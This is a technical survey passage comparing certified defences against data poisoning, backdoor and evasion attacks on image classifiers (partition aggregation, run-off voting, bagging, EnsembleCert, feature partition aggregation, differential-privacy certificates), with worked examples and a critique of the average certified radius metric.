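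The improvement comes from disagreement among the classifiers that share a training image. With k = 50 and d = 16 there are 800 classifiers, and each training image reaches 16 of them. Suppose 12 of the 16 that share one image vote for the leading label, one for the rival and three for other labels. An attacker who switches all 16 votes to the rival narrows the gap by 2 × 12 + 3 = 27 votes, compared with 32 under the older reasoning. The new certificate calculates this reduction for every part of the training set and adds up the largest reductions until they could close the gap.

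On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the method raised certified accuracy at ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, which brought the median certificate to at least ten changes. This modest gain required training 1,600 classifiers instead of 50, and clean accuracy barely changed. With the same classifiers, the new calculation gave larger certificates than the old one for about 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.2 changes. The guarantee is still deterministic because neither the partitioning nor the vote is random.

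### Holding a second round of voting

In the example with 250 classifiers, 31 vote for neither of the top two labels and contribute nothing to the certificate. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which every classifier votes for whichever of the first round's top two labels it scores higher.

If 25 of the 31 classifiers prefer class 3, it wins the second round by 145 votes to 105. Twenty changes could produce a tie, which class 1 would win, so the second-round vote is safe against 19. But the attacker can also interfere with the first round, either by lifting two other labels above class 3, which eliminates it, or by replacing class 1 with an opponent that is easier to promote in the second round. The certificate has to cover all these strategies, so it depends on the one that needs the fewest changes. If no other label has more than 20 votes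 in the first round, the first-round strategies need at least 40 changes, and the certificate rises from 10 to 19.

The second round can also reduce accuracy. If most of the 31 classifiers preferred class 1 to the first-round winner, class 1 might win despite coming second in the first round. Rezaei and colleagues observed slightly lower clean accuracy, and their method helps mainly against larger attacks. Compared with a single vote among the same classifiers, it raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on GTSRB.

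These gains need no extra training. For 250 partitions on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with d = 16. With 50 partitions, a run-off among the 50 ordinary classifiers certified more images against 15 or more changes than finite aggregation did with 1,600 classifiers. Rezaei and colleagues also combined the two methods, and the certificates remain deterministic in every version.

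Little of their largest reported gain, 27.7 points on CIFAR-10, came from the run-off. They trained 32 networks with different seeds on each of 50 partitions and averaged the scores within each partition. With a run-off, this certified 47.6% of the images against 20 changes, while finite aggregation with d = 32 certified 19.9%. The run-off added at most 3.7 points to the averaged networks on CIFAR-10. The rest of the gain is hard to explain by averaging alone, because the certified share was only 27.5% with 16 networks per partition. On GTSRB, going from 16 to 32 networks added less than half a point at the same attack size. Some other difference in training probably contributed to the CIFAR-10 gain.

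### Bagging, and what a random sample costs

Bagging is an old method for improving accuracy that trains each classifier on a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also resists poisoning. They draw a random sample of k images for each classifier, with repeats allowed, and usually train N = 1,000 classifiers.

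A sample avoids r altered images out of n with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. In the worst case, every classifier whose sample contains an altered image switches from the leading label to the rival. If the two labels' shares of the vote differ by g, the prediction is therefore safe as long as

2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ) < g.

With samples of k = 100 images drawn from the 60,000 in MNIST and a lead of 80 percentage points, the certificate covers up to 305 altered images. With that many altered, just under 40% of the samples contain at least one. Larger samples produce better classifiers but are more likely to include an altered image.

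Computing the true vote shares would require training on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues estimate them from the 1,000 classifiers, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. They keep the chance of even one false certificate across the 10,000 test images below 0.1% by dividing that probability among the images. Cohen and colleagues instead allow a 0.1% chance of error for each image. Jia and colleagues' stricter rule makes their estimates more cautious. With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, k = 500 and N = 1,000, even a unanimous vote can be certified against only about 65 altered training images.

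On MNIST with k = 100, bagging certifies 91.1% of the test images against 100 poisoned training images. Bagging counts an altered image as one change, while Deep Partition Aggregation counts it as two, so the methods are easy to compare wrongly. With 1,200 partitions, Deep Partition Aggregation certifies 92.1% of the test images against 100 inserted images, but 86.5% against 100 altered images, which it counts as 200 changes.

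The same difference affects a published comparison on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reports that, against ten poisoned images, Deep Partition Aggregation certifies more than 46% of test images and bagging less than 40%. It also notes that bagging's guarantee covers a somewhat more general attack. Against ten altered images, Deep Partition Aggregation certifies only 34%, so its lead may disappear or reverse.

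Bagging has the practical advantage of not requiring repeatable training, because the vote shares already average over random seeds. But its failure probability has to cover every input the system will ever classify, whereas a deterministic certificate does not weaken as more inputs arrive.

### Bounding every model that training could produce

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* tracks the training of a single model instead of limiting how many models a poisoned image can affect. For each parameter, it keeps a range that contains every value the parameter could take under any allowed attack. Each range starts as a single number because the attacker cannot change the initial parameters.

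Training adjusts the parameters in steps, each based on the average gradient over a batch of images. The gradient gives the direction in which changing a parameter would increase the error. In a simplified example, a batch has 100 images, each image's gradient for one parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker controls five images. Each of the five can move the average by at most 2/100, so together they can move it by at most 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step may leave the parameter up to 0.01 higher or lower than it would be without the attack. After 100 steps, the difference may be as large as 1 in either direction. In real training, the range of possible values grows faster, because the clean images' gradients depend on parameters that are themselves uncertain.

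After training, the method passes the test image through the network using the same interval calculation as for evasion, but with ranges for the parameters as well as the input. It has the same weakness of combining worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, the five images that push one parameter up the most are rarely the five that do the most harm to another.

The attack budget limits the number of poisoned images per batch, not in the whole training set. A certificate for five images per batch also covers an attacker who controls five images in total, but it is very conservative in that case because it assumes the attacker can poison five images in every batch. Large batches dilute the effect of each poisoned image, and short training runs leave less time for the ranges to widen. The guarantees are weaker for tasks with many classes than for tasks with two.

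On MNIST with flipped labels, no setting of this method did better than the label-only version of Deep Partition Aggregation. However, that defence used 3,000 models, whereas this method analyses a single model and usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. It can therefore certify an existing training procedure without changing it if the attacker can make only small changes to the images or labels. If the attacker can insert arbitrary images, the developer must also limit the size of each gradient.

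The most realistic experiments certify fine-tuning. One began with a network trained to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, using data that excluded the rarest disease in the dataset, and then retrained its dense layer on data that included this disease. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels were wrong in each batch, or 20% of the scans showing the new disease, so a hospital could still improve the classifier by retraining on new labels if fewer of them were wrong.

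### What exact certification can handle

Sosnin and colleagues' exact method avoids the looseness of ranges, but only on very small problems. Besides Halfmoons, they used datasets of 80 and 320 training points, again with a single linear layer. On all three datasets, bounds on the reachable parameters were too loose to certify any accuracy, partly because a poisoned point has more influence in a small dataset.

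The search still becomes difficult quickly as the number of flips grows. There are about 75 million ways to flip five of the 100 Halfmoons labels and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. The solver ran out of time at six, even though it uses bounds to rule out most combinations without trying them. The certificates are exact only for one random seed and one order of the training data. Each poisoned point must also replace an original one, so the threat model excludes attackers who add points without removing any.

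The method is more useful for studying attacks than for certifying systems in use. On a dataset of diabetes patients, for example, the solver found a way to change 50 of 320 target values so that the training error oscillated instead of settling. Results like this can show which attacks the faster methods overestimate.

### Counting the flips that each classifier can withstand

EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, drops the assumption that one flipped label can change a classifier's vote. It uses the number of flips needed to make each classifier vote for each rival class to find the fewest total flips that would change the ensemble's prediction.

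Suppose ten classifiers cast seven votes for class 3 and three for class 1. Moving two votes produces a tie, which class 1 wins, so the older formula certifies only one flipped label. But if the two least robust classifiers need 40 and 55 flips to switch to class 1, and making any other class win takes more flips, an attacker needs 95 flips and the certificate is 94.

A mathematical shortcut gives the number of flips for each classifier. As a neural network's layers grow infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. In one two-class version, with suitable settings, each training image contributes its label (1 or −1) times its similarity, and the sign of the total decides the class. Flipping a label reverses its contribution. If the contributions are 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, the total is 11. Flipping the largest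 reduces it to 3, and flipping the next reduces it to −3, so the prediction withstands one flip but not two. The best attack always flips the largest remaining contribution, so the exact number of flips can be found quickly.

With strong regularisation, which makes a model less sensitive to individual labels, the median on CIFAR-10 was up to 26.5% higher with 10 partitions than with 1,000. On MNIST, also with strong regularisation, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. With very weak regularisation, the medians improved as the number of partitions rose.

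The result shows that heavy partitioning can waste the robustness of a classifier that is already robust, but not that ten partitions are best overall. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions is much higher than EnsembleCert's 219 with ten, even though they used a simpler certificate and a stricter median that includes misclassified images. The two papers use the same kind of image features but train different classifiers on them.

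A kernel classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10, without partitions, kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. With 1,000 classifiers, Levine and Feizi's formula can certify robustness to at most 500 flips, no matter how robust each classifier is.

For a real network, the certificate is only approximate because the network's output differs from the kernel method's. With high probability, this difference shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. A developer who needs a proof could deploy the kernel classifier instead, or use EnsembleCert with looser bounds for finite networks.

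| Method | Largest or most demanding data | Models | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on reachable parameters | retinal scans in batches of 6,000; driving videos | small convolutional networks, with only the dense layers retrained | changed images or labels, counted per batch |
| Exact optimisation | 80 to 320 training points | one linear layer | changed or replaced points |
| EnsembleCert | MNIST and CIFAR-10, with features from a separately trained network | mainly infinitely wide networks with one hidden or convolutional layer | flipped labels only |

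### Adding noise during training

Randomised smoothing can also certify robustness to small changes in training images. Weber and colleagues do this by training classifiers on noisy copies of the dataset and taking a vote among them. According to Levine and Feizi, the certificate does not cover changed labels, and for deep networks it holds only with high probability.

Such methods handle small changes spread over many images better than a few completely altered images. Jia and colleagues tested a related method that randomly flips pixel values and labels and certifies predictions against a given number of changed values. Replacing one MNIST image can change 784 pixels and a label, so the certificate must cover 785 values. On the ones and sevens in MNIST, this method certified none of the test images against 50 poisoned images, while bagging certified 96.95% of them.

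Differential privacy offers another way to use noise. The training method DP-SGD limits the size of each image's gradient and adds noise to every step, so that no single image can influence the model much. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) converts this limit on influence into a certificate for inserted and deleted images, and can combine it with noise on the test image to cover joint attacks. For ten changes, it calculates 11 bounds, one for each mix of insertions and deletions, and uses the worst. This gives larger certificates than a single bound for all the mixes.

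The certificates are probabilistic and require training many models to estimate how often the models predict each label. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. The noise can reduce accuracy. The work also identifies an error in an earlier privacy-based certificate by Liu and colleagues, whose analysis did not account for the fact that the attacker's influence on each training step grows with the number of poisoned images. Certificates from that analysis may therefore be too large, and evaluators should correct them before using them as a baseline.

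## Certifying against changes to training and test data together

A backdoor attacker changes both the model and the test image. Separate evasion and poisoning certificates do not protect against this combined attack, because an evasion certificate holds for one trained model and a poisoning certificate holds for one unaltered test image.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

Let f be the classifier trained on clean data, f′ the one trained on poisoned data, x the clean test image, and x′ the altered one. An evasion certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x), and a poisoning certificate proves that f′(x) = f(x). Neither equation includes f′(x′), the prediction that an attacker who changes both training and test data wants to control.

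The BadNets attack exploits this gap. A clean network should still recognise a digit with one bright corner pixel, and the backdoored network classifies ordinary digits almost as well as the clean one. The false label appears only when the backdoored network is given a digit with the bright pixel. Both certificates could therefore be valid for every test digit while the attack succeeds more than 99% of the time.

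A poisoning certificate for the altered test image x′ would cover changes to both training and test data, but x′ can be any image within the evasion radius, and each would need its own certificate. Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image already allows about 17 billion images (1,024 positions with 256³ colours each). A joint certificate has to bound the effect of both changes in a single proof.

### Poisoning that shrinks evasion certificates

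An attacker can weaken an evasion defence by altering only the training data. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) altered training images so that smoothed classifiers trained on them would have small certified radii for one class, ships in CIFAR-10 and the digit 8 in MNIST. They kept the labels correct and changed no pixel value by more than 0.03 on CIFAR-10 or 0.1 on MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1.

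The attack solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner one trains a network on the poisoned data with a smoothing defence, and the outer one adjusts the poisoned images to reduce that network's certified radii. Mehra and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on the final poisoned images and certified 500 clean test images of the chosen class. The table gives average certified ℓ2 radii for σ = 0.25, with misclassified images counted as zero.

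| Training method | Ships, clean data | Ships, poisoned data | Eights, clean data | Eights, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| MACER, which trains for large radii | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the share of ships given the correct label and any certificate fell from 86% to 27%. As a control, Mehra and colleagues tried a faint watermark with the same limit on each value. It reduced the average radius for ships only to 0.47.

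The attacks on MACER and SmoothAdv used rougher approximations of the training method than the attack on noisy training did, to save computation. Poison designed for noisy training also worked well against both. The table therefore does not show that MACER and SmoothAdv are safer than noisy training.

An attack designed for ordinary training was far less effective against a network trained on noisy images. It cut an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class in CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 0.4%, but cut the noise-trained network's accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%. A defence that withstands old poisoning attacks may therefore fail against one designed to defeat it.

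Mehra and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier in one dimension, fitted by least squares to two classes of equal size. Its boundary lies at the average of all training points, so if the class averages are 0 and 4, the boundary is at 2. Moving every training point of the lower class down by 1 moves the boundary to 1.5, and a clean test point at 0 loses a quarter of its certified radius.

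Poisoning had a similar effect on the neural networks. It reduced the average ℓ2 change that an actual attack needed to fool the smoothed classifier on ships from 1.75 to 0.13. The poisoned network's certificates were therefore still valid, and they were small because the decision boundary had moved closer.

Developers who use clean test images to certify the network they deploy could notice this, but they would have to look at each class separately. If the other nine classes are unaffected, a fall of 0.46 in one class lowers the average over the CIFAR-10 test set by only 0.046.

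### One pixel position, one vote

Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence, feature partition aggregation, covers changes to training and test data with one certificate. It divides the pixel positions among T base classifiers. Each classifier trains on all the images but receives only its own positions, with the rest set to zero, and receives the same positions of the test image. An altered position therefore affects only one vote, whether the attacker alters it in any number of training images, the test image or both.

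Let A be the set of positions altered in at least one training image, and B the set altered in the test image. A certificate of r guarantees the prediction as long as

|A ∪ B| ≤ r.

If the attacker alters six positions in the training images and ten in the test image, and two positions are common to both, the attack counts as 14 changes.

The certificate r uses the same formula as Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training images instead of the pixel positions. It is half the vote gap between the top two labels, rounded down, after subtracting one vote if the runner-up would win a tie. If 115 classifiers cast 62 votes for cat (class 3), 34 for dog (class 5) and 19 for other labels, cat wins ties and r = 28 / 2 = 14. The guarantee is deterministic as long as each classifier depends only on its own pixels and the labels, and training is repeatable. Hammoudeh and Lowd randomly shift,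 flip and partly erase training images to improve accuracy, but only after removing the pixels that a classifier must not receive. If they shifted the images first, a forbidden pixel could move into a permitted position and invalidate the proof.

The defence can also use the run-off election, in which all classifiers choose between the two leading labels in a second round. This raised certified accuracy by up to 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10.

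### Why evenly spaced pixels work better

A large certificate requires many individually correct classifiers, so each one needs useful pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixel positions row by row and assign them to the T classifiers in turn, so the first classifier gets positions 1, T + 1, 2T + 1 and so on. Each classifier's pixels are then spread across the whole image, including the centre, where the object usually is, and avoid the near-identical neighbours that a random division may group together. Giving each classifier one solid block of pixels worked much worse than a random division, because the pixels in a block are similar and many blocks miss the centre.

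On CIFAR-10, even spacing added up to 15.6 points with 25 classifiers, but at most 5.8 points with 115, the number that gave the best median. The arrangement of pixels matters less when each classifier has so few. On MNIST, even spacing can do worse than a random division at small radii. With 80 classifiers and one altered pixel, it certified 68.0% of images, compared with 72.2% for a random division.

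Some values of T also divide the pixels poorly among the classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so with 32 classifiers each would receive a single column. With 160, five times the width, each receives six or seven pixels from one column. A plain vote with 160 classifiers certified 27.8% of images against 26 altered positions, compared with 33.5% for 115 classifiers and 35.6% for 250. Hammoudeh and Lowd left the worst choices of T out of their tables of medians, so anyone reusing the method should check T against the image width.

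Another variant used overlapping shares, modelled on finite aggregation. With 25 classifiers on CIFAR-10, overlap improved on a random division by up to 3.5 points, but an even spacing was usually better and needed fewer classifiers.

### Results against randomised ablation

The main comparison is with randomised ablation, which covers only evasion and takes a vote over predictions on copies of the test image with most pixels hidden. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested Levine and Feizi's original version and one that uses Jia and colleagues' tighter analysis from 2022. They allowed up to 100,000 copies per prediction and a failure probability of 0.0001. They also widely varied the main setting that trades accuracy for robustness in each method, which is the number of classifiers in their own method and the number of pixels kept in randomised ablation.

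The table compares the best medians with those of the tighter version of ablation. The last column gives the accuracy of feature partition aggregation at a setting where its median only matches ablation's.

| Dataset | Median, feature partition | Accuracy | Median, ablation | Accuracy | Feature partition accuracy at ablation's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 62.4% | 10 pixels | 64.7% | 75.0% |
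| MNIST | 12 pixels | 87.2% | 10 pixels | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 4 features | 76.1% | 1 feature | 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames | 3 features | 65.5% | 1 feature | 67.2% | 84.6% |

Robustness greatly reduces accuracy with either method. A single network without a defence classifies 95.4% of CIFAR-10 and 99.6% of MNIST correctly, so achieving the median of 13 pixels lowers accuracy by 33 points.

The CIFAR-10 median also barely reaches 13. At 13 positions, certified accuracy is 50.04%, or 5,004 of the 10,000 test images. Five fewer certified images would have reduced the median to 12. Ablation's best setting certifies 47.5% at 13 pixels, so the methods differ by less than their medians of 13 and 10 suggest.

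Most of feature partition aggregation's lead over ablation on images comes from the run-off. With a plain vote, it certifies 47.7% on CIFAR-10 at 13 positions, almost the same as ablation. On MNIST at 12 positions, it certifies 39.1% with a plain vote and 50.5% with the run-off, while ablation certifies 39.4%. But ablation's percentages cover changes to the test image only, so equal percentages would still favour feature partition aggregation. On the two tabular datasets, its lead is large even though the run-off makes no difference.

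Certification is between 235 times (MNIST) and 3,134 times (Weather) faster than with ablation, but training takes longer on images. The 115 CIFAR-10 classifiers took 17.4 hours to train on one GPU, compared with 1.7 hours for ablation's single network. Ablation also needs 15 hours to certify the 10,000 test images, so the two evaluations take about the same total time. Faster certification saves time later, when a system has to certify every new input. Developers with enough hardware can also train all the classifiers at the same time.

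Feature partition aggregation was also faster to train on the tabular datasets. Training its 31 sets of decision trees for Weather took less than five minutes, compared with 87 minutes for ablation.

### Stickers of different shapes

A pixel certificate also covers patches, so Hammoudeh and Lowd could compare their 180-classifier defence with methods designed for patches. The patches they used were a 5 × 5 square and all eight 24-pixel rectangles, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

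| Method | 24 pixels, worst shape | 24 pixels, best shape | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature partition aggregation | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Randomised ablation (tighter version) | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| Derandomised smoothing, for patches | 0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| BagCert, for patches | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

BagCert does 19 points better against a single square patch, but the gap almost disappears for long, thin patches. The patch defences lose much or all of their guarantee if the attacker can use several patches or alter the training data.

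The 0% for derandomised smoothing probably comes from its use of vertical bands. Each band is four pixels wide, so a patch one pixel high and 24 wide touches 27 of the 32 bands, which leaves too few untouched votes. The same patch turned upright would touch only four bands.

### Nine pixels per classifier

Dividing 1,024 positions among 115 classifiers leaves each with eight or nine pixels, less than 1% of the image. The median of 13 therefore depends on CIFAR-10 images being partly recognisable from so few pixels.

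In an extreme case reported by Hammoudeh and Lowd, each of 1,024 classifiers receives a single pixel, and the run-off still labels 35.5% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Colour at a fixed position is evidently related to the class, perhaps because ships and aeroplanes often have blue backgrounds. A defence can use such regularities without recognising any object. In MNIST, a stroke at a given position is informative because the digits are centred and similar in size.

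On a full-size ImageNet photograph, 115 classifiers would have about 436 pixels each, roughly the size of a 21 by 21 image. That is more than nine pixels, but the task has 1,000 classes. Wang and Feizi trained a full network that reached only 52.5% on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, so a vote among classifiers that each see 436 pixels may well stay below the 50% needed for any median. This is an extrapolation, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did not run the experiment.

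### How far the 1.25 million pixels reach

Hammoudeh and Lowd certify 41.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions against changes to 25 pixel positions. Their figure of 1.25 million altered pixels comes from this result. The attacker may choose any colours but has to use the same 25 positions in every image. Changing 10,000 pixels chosen at random from the whole training set would probably affect all 1,024 positions, far more than the guarantee covers.

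In another respect, the figure is too low. The proof counts affected classifiers rather than altered positions, and with 180 classifiers, each has five or six positions. An attacker who alters all the positions belonging to 25 classifiers, about 140, still changes at most 25 votes. The certificate therefore holds against some attacks on many more than 25 positions, but the reported figure must cover the worst case, in which every altered position belongs to a different classifier.

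### What happens if labels change too

Every classifier learns from the full list of labels, so one false label could in principle change all the votes. The main guarantee therefore requires correct labels and does not cover backdoors such as BadNets.

Two proven extensions also cover flipped labels. In the first, each classifier trains on its own pixels from only its own share of the images. In the second, it trains on its own pixels from every image but receives labels only for its share. In both cases, one false label affects only one vote, so the certificate covers any mix of altered positions and flipped labels that totals at most r. An attack that places a one-pixel trigger in images and flips 12 of their labels would count as 13 changes.

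Hammoudeh and Lowd give no measurements for either extension. The first would leave each of 115 CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 435 images of nine pixels each, so accuracy would probably fall a lot. The second loses less information but depends on how well the classifiers can learn from unlabelled images.

### RAB and the total length of the change

RAB, the defence by Weber and colleagues, votes among classifiers trained on noisy data. Its guarantee covers changes to the training set up to a limit on their total ℓ2 length. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, RAB guarantees with high probability that the clean and poisoned training sets lead to the same prediction for the test image with the trigger. In the earlier notation, this means f′(x′) = f(x′). It does not establish that f(x′) = f(x), so a trigger could still fool even the clean model.

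The sources disagree on whether RAB gives a joint guarantee. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it the only other defence against evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists it among methods that do not capture joint changes to training and test data. The equation supports the second reading. The paper also names earlier joint defences that Hammoudeh and Lowd do not count, including BagFlip (2022) and PECAN (2023), but describes them as limited to narrow threat models.

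RAB's largest reported certificate on CIFAR-10 is at most 3. Changing three colour pixels from black to white already reaches this length (√9 = 3), and Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast these three pixels with the 1.25 million pixels for their own method, feature partition aggregation. The comparison uses the attack least favourable to RAB. A limit of 3 also covers changes of one brightness level to up to about 585,000 colour values anywhere in the training set. Feature partition aggregation gives no guarantee against most such attacks, because they can alter every pixel position.

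### Adding test-time noise to a poisoning defence

The 2026 paper on differential privacy combines two separate defences into a joint one. It treats training and testing as a single random procedure M, whose input X consists of the training set and the test image. The attacker may make up to R changes to the training set and move the test image by up to a distance ρ, which gives an altered input X′. The procedure's privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest number for which

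P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ(ε)

holds for every such change and every set of outcomes S. A small δ(ε) means that the attacker cannot shift the results much. If the leading label has a probability of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, the prediction is safe when

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability the attacker can give the leading label. The second is one minus the highest probability the attacker can give the runner-up. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when the leading label stays ahead.

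Profiles are useful because standard software can combine them even when the random steps are of different kinds. For Deep Partition Aggregation with noise on the test image, the combination takes one line. Treat the vote as picking one of N classifiers at random. With R changes to the training set, the chance of picking an affected classifier is at most R/N, and the proof assumes that the attacker controls its answer completely. Otherwise only the noise matters, with its own profile δ_b:

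δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) δ_b(ε).

For N = 100 classifiers and R = 5 changes, this is 0.05 + 0.95 δ_b(ε). If the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5 and the attacker moves the test image by 0.25, then δ_b is 0.197 at ε = 0, and δ is 0.05 + 0.187 = 0.237. If the leading label has 90% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, each of the two terms is at least 0.9 − 0.237 = 0.663. Their sum is at least 1.33, which certifies the prediction against both changes together. The best choice of ε raises each term to 0.735.

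With Gaussian noise and a leading share of p, the condition reduces to a formula for the certified test radius:

ρ < σ × [ Φ⁻¹( (p − R/N) / (1 − R/N) ) − Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − R/N)) ) ].

For R = 0, this is the ordinary smoothing radius σΦ⁻¹(p). The next table uses the values from the example.

| Changes to the training set | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified ℓ2 radius on the test image | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.25 | none |

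Allowing for five changes to the training set reduces the test radius by only 7%. The larger reduction comes before those changes are considered, because each classifier is trained on a hundredth of the data and has to reach a high vote share on a noisy test image.

The theorem counts a substituted image as one change, but an evaluator who uses Levine and Feizi's partition rule should still count it as two.

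### Reading a two-dimensional result

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* tests the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It compares Deep Partition Aggregation with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, and adds Gaussian noise to the test image in both cases. Each curve in the results shows how certified accuracy falls as more training images are inserted or deleted, for a fixed size of test change.

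A single median cannot summarise such a result, because a defence may do better than another at one test radius and worse at a different one. An evaluator should first choose a relevant test radius and then read its curve. The number of partitions also caps every curve, at 49 insertions or deletions with the 100 partitions used on CIFAR-10 and at 64 with the 130 used on MNIST. The paper has no table of values for these curves, so later work must repeat the experiments to compare with it precisely.

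As with other randomised defences, the certificates hold only with high probability. All the models start from a network trained on ImageNet, so the guarantee covers poisoned MNIST or CIFAR-10 images but assumes that nobody has tampered with ImageNet or the starting network.

In a second experiment on MNIST, the attacker can slightly change a number of training images and also change the test image by 0.2 in ℓ2 norm. Noise on the training images partly hides these changes, so the proof multiplies the training part of the profile by 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, where r is the length of the change to a training image. This factor is 0.38 when r = σ = 0.2.

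The factor does not depend on how many images the attacker moves, which is correct if r limits the combined length of all the changes. However, the description of the experiment suggests that r limits each image separately. In that case, moving 16 images by 0.2 each gives a combined length of 0.8, and the factor should be 0.95. Evaluators should check which limit r represents before relying on those curves.

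### An attack that none of these certificates covers

Existing certificates still do not cover the attack by Mehra and colleagues. If an attacker alters all 5,000 ships in the CIFAR-10 training set by up to 0.03 per value, the changes can touch all 1,024 pixel positions, so feature partition aggregation cannot certify against them. Their combined ℓ2 length can reach 118, about 40 times RAB's largest certificate. A vote among 100 partitions can tolerate at most 49 insertions or deletions, far fewer than the 5,000 altered images. Each image looks normal and has the right label, so inspecting the data may not help either. Certifying the finished model class by class, on test images from a trusted source, would at least reveal the smaller radii.

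## Comparing two defences fairly

A comparison can rank two defences wrongly even if every certificate is valid. A single summary number may hide the radii at which the higher-scoring defence is worse. Researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rival, used far more computation for it, or certified too few images to tell the two apart.

### When the median and the average disagree

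Median certified robustness is only one point on the certified accuracy curve. Papers on randomised smoothing often report the average certified radius (ACR) instead. This is the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero, and equals the area under the curve.

In the invented example with ten test images, the radii of the eight correctly classified images add up to 46 pixels, so the ACR is 4.6. If image A's radius rose from 12 to 100, the ACR would rise to 13.4, but the median would stay the same.

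The two figures can rank real classifiers in opposite orders. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of training the base classifier. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results for noise of standard deviation σ = 1.

| Training method | ACR | Certified at radius 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 | at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
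| Noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Sun and colleagues' own method | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

Training on noisy images has the lowest average certified radius (ACR) but is the only method with a median certified radius, because the other three certify fewer than half the images even at radius 0. The certified accuracy curves cross near a radius of 0.5, so the better choice depends on how much an attacker can change the image.

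### A high score for a constant classifier

ACR can reward a classifier that has learned nothing. Sun and colleagues consider one that returns the most common class for every input. Noise cannot change its answer, so on images of that class all N noisy copies receive the right label, and the certified radius is the largest that sampling allows, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). With K classes, at least 1/K of the images belong to the most common one. Therefore

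ACR ≥ (σ / K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

which grows without limit as N increases.

The score grows extremely slowly with the number of copies. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores only 0.38, and beating 0.844 would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image. Raising σ to 10 would lift the score to 3.8 without more copies, but researchers normally compare methods at equal σ. A constant classifier is therefore unlikely to top a published table, but the same effect can reverse the ranking of methods whose scores are closer.

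Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on an example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class, and the other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The ACR figures in the first three rows are theirs, and the last row follows from the same formulas.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier, radius on the half it gets right | Constant classifier, ACR | 90% classifier, ACR |
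|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.13 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
| 200 | 1.83 | **0.913** | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | **1.91** | 1.26 |

With 50 copies, the second classifier gets 45 correct votes, which gives a lower confidence bound of 71% on its true share. More copies raise this bound, but they also raise the constant classifier's maximum radius. The two scores grow at different rates, so the lead changes twice. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead because the second classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, however many copies the evaluator draws.

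Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this confusion. At radius 0.5, for all four budgets, the second classifier certifies every image and the constant one certifies only half.

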